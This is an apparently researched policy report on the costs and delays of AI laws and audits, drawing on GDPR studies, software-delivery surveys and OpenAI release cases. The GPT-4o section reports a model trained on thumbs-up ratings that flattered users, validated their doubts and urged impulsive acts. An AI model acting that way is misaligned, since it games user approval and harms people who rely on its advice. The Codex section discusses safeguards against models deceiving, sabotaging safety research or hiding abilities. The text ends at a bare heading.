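Renda and colleagues used the Standard Cost Model, a method many governments apply to new rules. It involves listing every activity a rule requires, estimating how many minutes each takes, and multiplying the time by an hourly wage. They took most of their time estimates from a German government table and used a wage of €32 an hour, the EU average for the information and communication sector. They then added purchases, such as extra data and security tests, and a share of the salaries of new staff. They calculated these costs for a hypothetical "AI unit", a system that costs €170,000 to develop.

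| Requirement | Hours of work (rounded) | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | 86 | €2,763 |
| Documents and record-keeping | 37 | €4,390 |
| Information for users and authorities | 113 | €3,627 |
| Human oversight | 27 | €7,764 |
| Robustness and accuracy | 79 | €10,733 |
| All five | 343 | €29,277 |

Compliance costs total 17% of the development cost. Documents and information, the two items closest to a transparency requirement, come to €8,017, or just under 5% of the development cost. Most of the rest pays for changes to the system or to how people supervise it.

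Because companies already do some of this work without a law, Renda and colleagues lowered the figure for 2025 by 36%, to €18,629. They based this reduction on assumptions rather than measurements. They assumed that the best-prepared sector, information technology, would avoid half the cost, ranked the other sectors by how heavily they use data, and assumed that most would catch up partly or fully by 2025.

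The estimate is also based on a wage of €32, which experts at a workshop told the researchers was too low for AI specialists. If that wage and the salaries of the new staff were twice as high, the annual cost before any saving would be about €53,000, or 31% of the development cost.

The estimates base compliance costs on how much a company spends on development and don't account for how often it releases software, which is their largest gap for companies that release often. Two teams with the same budget would pay the same, even if one updated its product every week and the other once a year. The estimates also suit a modest business product much better than a flagship model. A model that cost €170 million would count as 1,000 units and incur €29 million a year in compliance costs, although its documentation would not need to be 1,000 times as long.

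Renda and colleagues separately estimated that having an outside body assess one unit for certification would cost €16,800 to €23,000, including the company's own paperwork. A company without a quality management system, the written procedures it uses to control its work, would pay €193,000 to €330,000 to create one and €71,400 a year to maintain it. The quality management figures are based largely on two interviews with a specialist at Philips, who described a firm with 100 employees launching a single medical device. Six of the 11 people who answered a workshop survey considered these figures the most realistic.

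The study does not estimate delay, but two of the certificates it uses for comparison give some idea of it. A French security certificate for IT products takes about three months, and a similar Dutch one takes up to two months. An outside assessment of that length would delay a product far more than the paperwork would. Under the final Act, this delay would mainly affect AI inside products that already need outside approval.

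### How €29,277 became €31 billion

In 2021 the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, calculated that the EU's AI Act would cost European businesses €10.9 billion a year by 2025 and €31 billion over five years. CEPS, the institute that led the original study, objected to both the total and the Center's method in *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021).

The Center had applied the 17% to all AI spending, but the main duties cover only high-risk systems, which Renda and colleagues assumed to be 10% of the total. It also had not subtracted the cost of work that companies would do anyway. The study's highest figures for the EU from 2021 to 2025 add up to €31.3 billion without either correction. With both, the total for those years is €2.4 billion, about a thirteenth as much.

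The 10% is also an assumption. The Commission expected high-risk systems to make up 5% to 15% of the total, which would put the five-year cost between about €1.2 billion and €3.6 billion. These forecasts assumed the law would apply by 2022, but its high-risk duties have still not begun.

A second disputed figure is the €400,000 that a small business might pay for one high-risk product. It appears to combine the highest set-up cost of a quality management system with a year's maintenance. Axel Voss (2022), a German member of the European Parliament, used it to argue that a typical small company with €10 million in turnover and a 10% profit margin would lose 40% of its profits.

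Commission officials told Tech Monitor, a trade publication, that such a case would be "truly exceptional" because most of the companies concerned already have quality management systems under product-safety law. The Center's author, Ben Mueller, stood by his calculation. ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021) reports that Commission staff had left the cost of these systems out of the official impact assessment for the same reason. Because of this omission, Haataja and Bryson (2021), in *What costs should we expect from the EU’s AI Act?*, insist on treating that assessment and the supporting study as separate sources.

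The Commission's reply is convincing for a maker of medical scanners, but much less so for a start-up that sells hiring software, which product-safety law has never covered. The 40% figure, however, compares a mostly one-time cost with one year's profit. If Voss's company spread the set-up cost over five years, it would lose 11% to 14% of its profits each year. That is still a serious burden, though it would be smaller if the company sold several products under the same system.

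The old total is still cited, as in the headline of The Parliament Magazine's *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators*. The article estimated that a company with 50 workers could face €320,000 to €600,000 in initial costs and up to €150,000 a year afterwards.

### Newer official figures

The European Commission's latest estimates are in *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), the proposal that led to the 2026 postponement. It projects savings of €297 million to €433 million for businesses, public authorities and others. Eunews (2025) reports that at least €225 million a year would come from extending lighter rules, including simpler technical documentation, to "small mid-caps", companies just above the size limit for small and medium-sized firms.

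The estimated savings from simpler rules for one group of companies are surprisingly large. They equal a third to two-thirds of the whole cost of the high-risk duties in the EU, which Renda and colleagues put at €347 million to €726 million for 2025. Either that total was too low, the savings estimate is too high, or the two estimates cover different costs.

The newer figures are not an independent check, because much of the analysis behind them builds on the 2021 assessment. The Commission carried out no new impact assessment, saying the changes were technical. The law that Parliament and the member states adopted differs from the proposal, although the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) kept the simpler documentation for smaller companies. According to the European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025), the Commission plans to evaluate the Act in 2029. Nobody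 can compare the forecasts with actual spending until companies have kept accounts under the high-risk rules.

### Estimates for the American laws

California, New York and Illinois regulate far fewer companies, and the cost estimates for their laws are much rougher. In 2025 Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a free-market think tank, used several language models to estimate how many hours a company would spend complying with New York's RAISE Act. First-year estimates ranged from about 1,100 to 2,800 hours. These were guesses based on the text of an early version of the bill, so only their order of magnitude is useful.

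At $200 an hour, 2,800 hours cost $560,000. That is about 0.1% of annual revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold for the law's main duties. Even if the estimate were ten times too low, the share would be about 1%. It would be smaller for the largest developers, which earn many times more than the threshold.

A delay could easily cost such a company more than the paperwork. Suppose a new model would raise its revenue by 10%, or $50 million a year. A four-week delay would cost $3.8 million in lost sales, almost seven times the $560,000 cost of the paperwork. Under the state laws, any such delay would come from the company's own safety framework.

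The price of the annual audits under Illinois's SB 315 is harder to predict because the first will not begin until 2028. A $2 million audit would cost a company at the $500 million revenue threshold 0.4% of its revenue. Whether auditors could do the work for that amount depends on how much access and testing the state expects.

The cost of complying with California's SB 53 also depends on decisions still to come. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) lists open choices in carrying out the law, including which companies the state should cover and how detailed their safety frameworks should be. John Bailey argues in AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) that lawmakers should begin with disclosure duties, because AI would soon outpace more detailed rules. A short public report costs little by these companies' standards, but requiring more detail could raise the cost.

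### What happened to software companies after the GDPR

When the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect in May 2018, economists had a chance to observe how companies react to a law, which forecasts cannot show. The GDPR limits how companies may use personal data and requires them to document what they do with it.

Rebecca Janssen, Reinhold Kesler, Michael Kummer and Joel Waldfogel studied 4.1 million apps in the Google Play Store from 2016 to 2019. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), they report that the GDPR led about a third of the available apps to leave the store, and that the number of new apps fell by half in the quarters after it took effect. Using a model of how developers enter the market and how users choose apps, they estimate that the law reduced the benefit users got from apps by about a third in the long run, before counting any gain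 in privacy.

The main weakness of the app study is its comparison group. Developers usually offer an app in many countries at once, so the researchers relied heavily on the timing of the change. If Google had removed low-quality apps in the same months, for instance, some of the exits would have been unrelated to the law.

Mert Demirer, Diego Jiménez Hernández, Dean Li and Sida Peng used seven years of records from a large cloud-computing provider to compare European companies with similar American ones before and after the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect. *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (2024) reports that the European companies stored 26% less data and did 15% less computing than they otherwise would have. The researchers calculated that companies behaved as if the GDPR had made data 20% more expensive on average.

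Both studies measure the effects of the whole GDPR, including its limits on collecting and using data. A duty to describe a model's training data does not stop a company from using the data, so its effect should be smaller. The AI Act's high-risk rules go beyond documentation and could discourage some small products, as the GDPR did small apps. The app results are a poor guide to the largest AI developers. Legal fees may lead someone who earns a few hundred euros a month from an app to give it up, but a developer with $500 million in revenue will not abandon a flagship model because it has to publish a report.

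### Why the first product of its kind waits longer

*Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (2017), by the economist Ariel Dora Stern, uses American approval records for high-risk medical devices to compare approval times for the first device of each kind with those for similar devices that followed. The first device spent 7.2 months (34%) longer in the approval process, which implies roughly 28 months rather than 21. Stern estimated the cost of this delay at more than 7% of the total cost of bringing such a device to market.

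Stern found that technical novelty explained little of the difference in FDA approval times for devices. Approval became considerably faster once the FDA had published objective guidelines for a type of device, which suggests that much of the delay came from uncertainty about what evidence the agency required. She also found that small companies were less likely to be first in a new market, perhaps because they could not afford the longer wait for approval.

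The seven-month figure does not apply to AI models, because neither the EU nor the three American states require government approval before release. Her finding about guidelines is still partly relevant, because delays in the standards for the EU's high-risk duties left companies similarly uncertain. Early, specific guidance could therefore save more time than requiring fewer documents.

### AI products that reached Europe late

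Companies have launched several well-known AI products later in the EU than elsewhere:

| Product | Launch elsewhere | Launch in the EU | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's chatbot Bard | March 2023 | July 2023 | Data protection |
| Meta AI, an assistant | September 2023 | March 2025, with text chat only | Data protection |
| Meta's Llama 3.2 models that read images | September 2024 | Licence excluded developers based in the EU | "Unpredictable" European regulation |
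| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | October 2024 | March 2025 | Competition law |
| OpenAI's video generator Sora | December 2024 | February 2025 | No specific law named |

The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models did not begin until August 2025, so no existing duty to document an AI model caused these delays. Companies could have been preparing for those rules, but they mostly gave other reasons. Sora was also unavailable at first in the United Kingdom and Switzerland, where the Act does not apply.

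The launch of Google's Bard is the closest case to a delay caused by documentation. In June 2023 the Irish data protection authority said Google had not shown it a data protection impact assessment, which the GDPR requires for risky uses of personal data. Google postponed the launch, answered the authority's questions and changed the product. A missing document can therefore delay a release when a regulator is waiting for it, although here the regulator also wanted better privacy protection.

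The dispute over Meta AI concerned the use of Europeans' public posts as training data, and a longer report would not have settled it. Apple objected to rules that require it to open parts of its phones to competitors. It was fighting those rules at the time and had a commercial interest in blaming them for the delay. The update that brought Apple Intelligence to European iPhones also added French, German, Italian and Spanish, so translation may explain part of the wait.

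The first flagship models released under the new duties reached Europe with no comparable delay. OpenAI launched GPT-5 in Europe and elsewhere at the same time, five days after the duties began in August 2025. But the Commission could not enforce the duties for another year, so these releases are only modest evidence that the duties do not delay products.

### Faster programming and slower review

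AI tools have made software much quicker to write, so an audit that takes the same number of days as before now takes up a larger share of the time needed to release an update. Suppose an update takes six days to write and four to review. If AI halves the writing time, the update takes seven days instead of ten, and review grows from 40% of the total to 57%.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analyses 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers at a medium-sized software firm from January 2024 to April 2026. Pull requests are proposed code changes that a colleague normally reviews before they take effect. In June 2025, the firm's chief technology officer told its engineers to use AI to double their output, measured in pull requests, within a year.

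The company reached its target in the tenth month. The average active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. The changes also became larger, so developers had not simply split their work into smaller pieces. The researchers compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI with that of colleagues in the same month, and attributed a roughly 1.5-fold increase to individual use of the tools. They could not tell how much of the remaining increase was due to AI.

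Reviewers could not keep up:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests reviewed by software | 19% | 84% |

The number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, but the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. By these figures, the number of changes that no person reviewed grew about ninefold. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but approved roughly twice as many as before without commenting. After the target was set, changes labelled as AI-written took about 20% longer than others to get from the first human review to final acceptance, even when the researchers compared work of similar size by the same author in the same month.

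Less human review did not produce an obvious rise in faults. The share of changes that engineers later reversed stayed flat, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues warn that these measures miss many defects and do not capture how easy the code will be to maintain. The data also come from a single company that was unusually favourable to AI, with no limit on what developers could spend on the tools.

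Code review and regulatory audits differ, but both need people who understand the system and have time to think about it. The result suggests a problem with rules that would require human approval of every change. If releases double and the number of reviewers does not, a company has to slow down, hire more reviewers or let them approve changes they have barely read. This firm, which had no legal duty to keep human review, moved most of the checking to software. A rule that required human review only for the riskiest changes would put much less pressure on reviewers.

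Cheaper development also changes the cost estimates. If AI halved the cost of building Renda and colleagues' notional system to €85,000 and compliance still cost €29,277, the burden would double to 34% of the development cost. The actual share would probably be lower than that, because AI can already draft much of the documentation.

### Whether compliance protects large companies

Critics of AI regulation often argue that it helps the companies it is supposed to restrain. Many compliance costs are fixed, so a large company can spread them over more sales. The highest estimate for setting up a quality management system and maintaining it for a year is 4% of annual turnover for a company with a turnover of €10 million, and 0.004% for one with €10 billion. If small rivals leave the market or never enter it, the large company may gain more from reduced competition than it spends on compliance.

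The UK government's *Evidence to support the analysis of impacts for artificial intelligence governance* criticizes studies that count only the direct cost of compliance, as Renda and colleagues' did. Their estimate of €29,277 per system does not show which companies will go out of business, how much of the cost customers will pay, or whether customers will buy more because they trust the product.

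The GDPR provides some evidence for the critics. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg tracked more than 27,000 websites' use of outside technology suppliers, such as advertising and analytics firms. In the week after the law took effect, the websites used 15% fewer suppliers for European visitors. They were more likely to drop small ones, and market concentration rose by 17%, with Google and Facebook gaining share. Most of the change had disappeared by the end of 2018, though it lasted in advertising. Websites seem to have trusted the largest suppliers to comply, and AI buyers could react the same way to a small developer with little documentation.

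AI laws in California, New York and the EU largely spare small companies the heaviest duties. California and New York reserve most of these duties for developers with more than $500 million in revenue, and the EU's strictest model rules apply only above an amount of computing that few start-ups can afford. A new company can compete for years before it reaches these thresholds, and by then it can pay for a compliance team. A company just below a threshold has a reason to stay there, but a cost of around 0.1% of revenue is unlikely to stop it from growing.

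The reply is weaker for the AI Act's high-risk systems. A five-person company that sells software for screening job applicants must meet the same basic requirements as a large one, though with simpler forms and procedures. It may also struggle to find out which rules apply to it. *Simplifying European AI Regulation* (2025), a policy paper based on interviews, concludes that the Act's overlap with other EU laws, such as those on medical devices, machinery and financial services, gave companies more trouble than the Act itself.

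Private contracts can also make exemptions ineffective. KIBV (2026), the German AI industry association, welcomed lighter rules for mid-sized companies but warned that larger firms could use contracts to pass their duties on to small suppliers. For example, a bank might refuse to buy a start-up's credit-scoring software unless the start-up promised to pay for any mistake and supply every document, including those about a language model it had rented from someone else. KIBV wants the law to prevent such transfers when the smaller company lacks the capacity and control to carry out the duty.

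## Surveys and interviews with developers and auditors

Company records show how long a check took but seldom why it came late or why somebody skipped it. Researchers have put those questions to developers and auditors directly. The largest surveys come from DORA (DevOps Research and Assessment), a programme that began in 2015 and has belonged to Google since 2018. It studies how teams write, release and run software, and its recent annual surveys have drawn between 3,000 and 5,000 responses. DORA has traditionally judged a team by four measures:

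- deployment frequency, or how often the team releases changes to users;
- lead time, from the moment an engineer submits a change until users have it;
- change failure rate, the share of releases that cause a fault and need repair;
- recovery time, or how long the team takes to restore service after a fault.

The first two measure speed and the other two measure stability. A team that makes 40 releases a month and has to repair two of them has a failure rate of 5%.

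### Approval by an outside board

Many companies send software changes to a change advisory board, a group of managers and specialists from outside the team who must approve each change before it goes live. Some set up these boards to comply with laws such as the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which governs financial reporting in the United States. In their 2018 book *Accelerate*, Nicole Forsgren, Jez Humble and Gene Kim used survey data to test whether the boards help. The data came from 2014 to 2017, according to Octopus Deploy's *Change Advisory Boards Don't Work*. Teams that needed outside approval released less often and took longer to deliver changes and recover from faults, but their failure rate was no lower. Team Topologies' *When DORA metrics meet governance in banking* quotes the book's conclusion that outside approval is "worse than having no change approval process at all".

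DORA studied the question again in 2019 and found similar results, which it summarises in *Streamlining change approval*. Its explanation is that slow approval makes teams save up changes. If a board meets every two weeks, a team that finishes two changes a day releases about 20 together, and when something breaks, the engineers have to work out which of the 20 caused it.

DORA recommends that a colleague review each change while the team is still working on it, and that teams rely on automated tests and monitoring to catch most faults. Regulators often forbid the person who writes a change from approving it. Peer review can satisfy that rule if the team's software records who approved each change, and an auditor can read those records later without delaying a release. The board that approves individual changes would instead coordinate teams and settle large trade-offs between speed and risk.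 DORA also found that teams did better when their members clearly understood the approval process, so a company can benefit just by explaining the process it already has.

*The Swedbank Outage shows that Change Controls don't work* (High Scalability, 2023) reports that the UK's Financial Conduct Authority reviewed about a million changes at financial firms and found that boards had approved more than 90% of the major ones. Some firms rejected no changes in 2019. Those boards may have approved changes without much thought, but teams may also prepare more carefully when they expect questions. In *The New Change Management*, the consultancy Forrester reports that its own research found a strong link between good change management and reliable service, but no such benefit from sending every change to a board.

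DORA's results are all correlations in what people report about their own teams. A bank with fragile old systems is more likely to have an approval board, and fragile systems slow releases with or without one. They also normally cause more failures, so if such a bank's failure rate is only average, the board may have reduced it, even though the survey would show no correlation between boards and failures.

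### Why safety audits may differ

DORA's failure rate counts faults that engineers notice and repair, such as an outage or a page that stops loading. It would not count the release of a model that gives criminals better help with cyberattacks, so an audit that blocked the release would leave the rate unchanged, however much harm it prevented. The rate also counts a five-minute interruption the same as a leak of medical records.

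A board usually reads a description of a change, and DORA warns that board members may be too far from the code to understand the consequences. Outside evaluators of an AI model, by contrast, run their own tests on it, often for days. They do this a few times a year for each developer, while a board may face hundreds of changes a month. DORA recommends that teams identify high-risk changes early and give them extra scrutiny. The EU Code takes roughly the same approach, since it calls for a new assessment only after a material change.

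The finding applies much better to a rule requiring outsiders to approve every prompt edit and filter adjustment. Such a rule would probably slow releases without reducing ordinary faults.

### What AI tools did to delivery

In 2024, DORA found that teams using more AI delivered software more slowly and less reliably. The speed result reversed a year later. *DORA 2025 State of AI-assisted Software Development Report* (DeBellis, Storer and colleagues, 2025) draws on nearly 5,000 survey responses and more than 100 hours of qualitative material. It describes AI as an amplifier that improves well-run organisations and worsens the problems of struggling ones. RedMonk (2025), an analyst firm, reports that 90% of respondents used AI at work, for a median of two hours a day.

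AI use was now associated with faster delivery, but still with more instability. In *2025 State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025), DORA interprets this as a sign that teams have adapted to the speed while the systems that should keep it safe have not. Google sells AI coding tools, so it had no commercial reason to invent the finding of more instability. The trend is less certain than the headlines suggest, because DORA has changed its methods. RedMonk explains that the 2025 report replaced the old ranking of teams, from low to elite, with seven types based on eight measures, including burnout.

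The blog post *The J-Curve Is Not a Waiting Game* (2026) cites a 2026 DORA report on the financial return from AI, in which incidents per pull request rose by 242% and monthly incidents by nearly 60%. These figures can hardly describe the same teams, because the number of pull requests would then have fallen by more than half, while the post reports that teams completed more work. The report's model also has the change failure rate rising from 5% to 6%, so a team that doubles its releases from 100 to 200 would have 12 failures instead of five. By contrast, He and colleagues saw no rise in the share of reversed changes at the firm they studied, so the effect probably varies a good deal between companies.

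### Who writes the documents, and how long it takes

DORA's questions concern software in general. Evidence on the documents that AI laws require comes from interviews with much smaller groups. In the summer of 2020, Heger, Marquis and colleagues asked 14 people at one large technology company to each fill in the datasheet proposed by Gebru and colleagues for a dataset they had recently used, and interviewed them before and after (*Understanding Machine Learning Practitioners' Data Documentation Perceptions, Needs, Challenges, and Desiderata*).

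Most participants spent between 30 minutes and three hours on the exercise. Only one of the 11 datasheets analysed had detailed answers throughout, and its author had spent five or six hours on the task. The other participants often wrote a single line or left a question blank, and only one participant asked a colleague to confirm an answer. One participant said, "My job is to ship stuff. Nobody rewards me for filling out paperwork."

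The hours are few compared with a four-week testing window, but they recur when the data change. Heger and colleagues asked for people with fixed datasets, yet ten of the 14 chose data that arrived continuously. For such data, some questions had no stable answer. One participant did not know what collection period to give, because the company had been collecting the data since its founding. Participants wanted software to fill in the answers and keep them current, which conflicts with Gebru and colleagues' aim of making people think. Few saw any connection between the questions and possible harm until the interviewers prompted them.

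Participants also said good documentation would save time by helping new colleagues, preventing duplicated work and sparing the dataset's creator from interruptions. One team had found a dataset useless because nobody had recorded where it came from. Much of the benefit goes to later users rather than the person who writes the document, so managers have to reward the work if they want it done well. The study covers a single company. The exercise was voluntary and used the full, unadapted list of questions, so the answers may be worse than those a legal duty would produce.

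Bhat and colleagues cite interviews with 45 practitioners at 28 organisations, who named documentation among the biggest challenges in putting machine learning into products. Chang and Custis (2022) interviewed 24 practitioners for *Understanding Implementation Challenges in Machine Learning Documentation* and concluded that companies need to decide why and how they document and what they include.

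### Reviews that arrive just before launch

Timing causes much of the friction. Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023), in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, interviewed 25 people, mostly current or former members of responsible-AI teams at technology and consulting companies. Product teams were usually friendly but resisted advice that would delay a launch. They often asked for an ethics review only after training the model, so a serious objection meant a scramble before the deadline. Interviewees had better experiences when they joined at the design stage, because the team could still change direction easily.

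Product managers controlled the time and money, and companies judged employees by measures such as revenue and monthly users. One interviewee left a job partly because they expected to have to tell teams to cancel a launch. A few companies required an impact assessment at the start of a project, and people there mostly liked it. Interviewees agreed that regulation would make executives take the work seriously, though some feared rules that ignored differences between products. They also wanted clearer standards. Engineers given a fairness tool would ask what score they had to reach, and often nobody could tell them.

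These accounts lean towards one side of the argument, since only four of the 25 interviewees worked in machine learning without a focus on responsible AI. The researchers had contacted more than 150 people, many of whom declined because of confidentiality agreements or legal advice. Those who agreed may have been more frustrated than most, or freer to talk.

An earlier study, *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (Rakova, Yang and colleagues, 2020), examined how a company's culture and structure affect the success of responsible-AI work. It found the same time pressure in 26 interviews at 19 organisations.

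### Records written afterwards

Between April and December 2025, Wang, Groth and colleagues interviewed 14 practitioners in the EU who already work under European rules (*Detective Work We Shouldn't Have to Do*, 2026). Ten worked in data or engineering roles, and four in legal and compliance roles at audit companies. The researchers recruited them through professional contacts and events, and used invented scenarios so that nobody had to admit to breaking the law.

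Teams usually wrote model cards and similar documents after finishing the work, and the documents soon went out of date. A data scientist at a bank spent weeks each year turning technical records into a 200-page compliance report. The engineers' tools recorded what had changed between two versions of a model, but not why it had changed or whether the new version used data under different legal conditions. Chatbots could summarise the code but could not keep the documents up to date as it changed.

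Deadlines also affected how people used data. One engineer said a team might experiment with a dataset of unclear origin to see if it helped, although others would have refused to use it. Another said that fixing a model's poor results for some groups became a negotiation, because the business still wanted the model live. Some teams treated legal approval as a single hurdle and then felt, as a compliance specialist put it, "free to do whatever we want" until the next major review. *Operationalizing the EU AI Act in Agile Software Development* (2026) cites a study by Neumann and colleagues in which practitioners bypassed company policies to keep up their pace. A rule can therefore appear to cause no delay when people are ignoring it.

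### Which duties developers find useful

Developers object to some requirements more than others. For *Engaged AI Governance*, Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos (2026) held a 90-minute workshop in November 2025 with eight staff at an AI start-up. Participants discussed 14 requirements drawn from the EU AI Act and charted their ideas for meeting them by effort and impact.

The developers rated logging as worth the considerable effort. They already wanted a tool to trace what the AI had done when a customer reported an error, and the same tool could meet the Act's logging duty. Telling users that they were dealing with AI needed almost no new work, because the product already did so. Technical documentation, data governance and formal risk management were rated high effort and low impact. Developers saw negligible benefit in technical documentation beyond compliance, and they worried about keeping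 it up to date.

Seven of the eight agreed that AI governance competed with product quality for time and resources. The company already had an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, but its developers were still unfamiliar with the duties for each product. The team also did not know whether to write the full documentation or wait, because the EU had not yet published the simplified form it had promised smaller companies.

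Jarvers was the company's AI governance officer, so colleagues may have been polite about the workshop. The start-up's products were not high-risk under the Act, and the researchers followed the results for only eight weeks. Their distinction is still useful for writing rules. Developers will do work that helps them find faults or serve customers, but they may treat documents meant only for inspectors as a formality. Inspectors still need some of those documents, because people other than a company's own engineers have an interest in how its system works.

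### What auditors lack

How quickly an auditor can work depends partly on the developer's records. When Wang and colleagues asked practitioners to imagine preparing for an audit, many could produce accuracy checks and some bias tests, but no connected account of the system's development from data collection to release. One could show only what the team had tested the previous month. If the developer has to reconstruct the rest, the auditor has to wait, even if the audit's own tests take only a day.

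Lack of access is the other obstacle, as the New York auditors found when software vendors withheld data. In *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022), Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini surveyed 152 people involved in algorithmic auditing and interviewed ten leaders in the field. They recommended mandatory independent audits against clearly defined standards and suggested that auditors might need accreditation. Without a common standard, an auditor and a client first have to agree on what to check, and a customer cannot easily compare the results of two audits.

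*Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure* (Ojewale et al., 2024) examined the tools auditors use, drawing on a collection of 390 tools and 27 interviews with 35 practitioners at 24 organisations. Twenty-two of the interviews were in North America and five were in Europe. Many tools help set standards or evaluate a system, but auditors had less support for discovering harms and for getting anyone to act on the results. Better test software alone would therefore remove only part of the delay from auditing.

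The interviewees came largely from the researchers' professional networks and included journalists, lawyers and campaigners as well as engineers. Their needs therefore differ from those of a team with a week to test a flagship model. Both studies also predate most of the pre-release tests that Charnock and colleagues criticise as too short.

### Early surveys on the EU AI Act

Surveys about the AI Act are small so far, and some come from people developing ways to help companies comply. *TechOps* (2025) describes how the designers of a set of documentation templates tested them. Many users, especially those without legal training, were unaware of the Act's documentation requirements. They wanted free templates and said that commercial compliance products were too expensive for small firms. The designers had an interest in finding a need for templates, but the low awareness is consistent with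 what Wang and colleagues heard from practitioners.

*From Obligation to Specification* (2026) asked 15 respondents 58 questions about their readiness for the Act, the effort it required and their willingness to use AI agents for compliance work. Seven of them (47%) spent less than ten hours a month checking legal requirements, including those of the GDPR. Some of those who gave a forecast expected this time to increase by 20% to 49%, or even 50%, once the Act fully applied. A 50% increase would take someone from ten hours a month to 15, about a tenth of one employee's working month.

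That is far less than the cost of a quality management system for a company starting from nothing, but the survey measured only the time spent identifying and checking legal duties, not how long releases waited for the result. Because the survey also explored demand for compliance software, it may have attracted people who already found the work burdensome. With 15 respondents, one person changes any percentage by almost seven points. The respondents were also forecasting their work under high-risk duties that had not yet begun.

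## Case reports of releases and incidents

Unlike survey answers, which describe people's work in general, an account of one release can show who had doubts about it, what the tests measured and why the company went ahead. Three OpenAI cases are documented in unusual detail: an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users, a coding model that critics say broke a promise in the company's safety framework, and a break-in by models still being tested.

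### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The update combined several changes, including fresher data, better use of ChatGPT's memory and a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. According to OpenAI, each change had looked beneficial by itself. Together they seem to have weakened the main training signal, which had limited flattery. The new version praised users too much, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

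Most of the results before launch were good. The model did well on prepared questions, and the small number of users who tried it in an A/B test liked it. Some of OpenAI's in-house experts thought its behaviour felt "slightly off", but they were more concerned about tone and style than about flattery. None of the tests required for launch measured flattery, although OpenAI was researching related problems such as emotional reliance. The company chose to rely on the test results rather than the experts' impressions.

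The A/B test was badly suited to finding this fault because it relied on measures such as thumbs-up ratings, and the update had trained the model partly to earn those ratings. Flattery would therefore improve a model's results on the test. Running the same test for another month would probably have produced the same result with greater statistical confidence.

In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. The software developer Willison (2025) called that post "relatively thin" but compared the longer account of 2 May to a good report on a service outage. OpenAI published both voluntarily, since neither SB 53 nor the EU's duties for general-purpose models applied yet. The company had expected the GPT‑4o update to have a subtle effect, so it did not announce the update in advance and put little about it in the release notes.

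The current rules might not have made much difference. The EU Code of Practice requires reassessment only when a change materially undermines the company's safety argument, and a company that expects a subtle change in personality is unlikely to think it meets that threshold. OpenAI concluded that there is "no such thing as a 'small' launch". If so, any rule that lets developers judge the size of a change will miss some changes that matter.

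### Fast correction or a longer wait

The record gives some support to fast release. Users had the faulty version for roughly five days before OpenAI fully restored the old one. If each of GPT-4o's five major updates in its first year had waited for 20 business days of testing, users would have spent about 20 weeks of that year without an improvement that was ready. Most of that delay would not have helped, because running the wrong tests for longer would still have missed the flattery.

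However, a rollback only limits the harm. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, and OpenAI acknowledged that many people used it for deeply personal advice. Tuesday's rollback could not undo any decision a user had made that weekend with the model's encouragement, such as leaving a job or stopping a treatment. Nobody has published a count of such cases, so the harm avoided (H in the break-even rule) remains unknown.

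OpenAI also had quicker options than a four-week wait. It could have held the rollout at 5% of users for a few days, which would have exposed about 25 million weekly users instead of 500 million. That group is still large enough to produce plenty of complaints, though OpenAI would have had to read them and not just count the ratings. A test for flattery would have been even quicker. Petri, which came out six months later, scores conversations for flattery.

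OpenAI promised to treat problems with personality, reliability, deception and hallucination as reasons to block a release, even when the only evidence is an expert's impression and the A/B test looks good. It also planned to add tests for flattery and to offer some models to volunteers in an "alpha" phase. These rules will sometimes delay a sound update because a tester was wrong, but a delay of a day or two is acceptable for a product that so many people rely on.

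### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex in early February 2026, about five weeks after SB 53 took effect. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the model was the first to reach the "high" level for cybersecurity risk in the company's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework. At that level, the framework called for safeguards against a model deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities.

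The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released the model without those safeguards. Nolan (2026) explains in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that this would matter legally because SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own frameworks and forbids misleading statements about whether they do.

OpenAI replied that the critics had misread a passage it admitted was "ambiguous". In the model's system card, the company had written that the safeguards were necessary only when high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It judged that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability, based on indirect tests and the opinion of internal experts. OpenAI also said it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy.

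The critics disputed both parts of this answer. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode read the documents and did not find them ambiguous. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously, so the company could not be sure the new one fell short. In its view, OpenAI should at least have clarified an unclear rule before the release that depended on it.

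That last criticism is hard to answer, because under SB 53 OpenAI could have amended the passage and released the model on the same day. But an open amendment would have shown that the company was narrowing a safeguard just as a model first triggered it. OpenAI instead published a clarification in the system card, which presented the narrower meaning as the original one.

The California attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and no penalty or court ruling appears to have become public since, so the complaint has not established that OpenAI broke the law. The duty to follow a framework did not delay this release, because the dispute began only after the model went on sale.

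### Whether enforceable promises become vaguer

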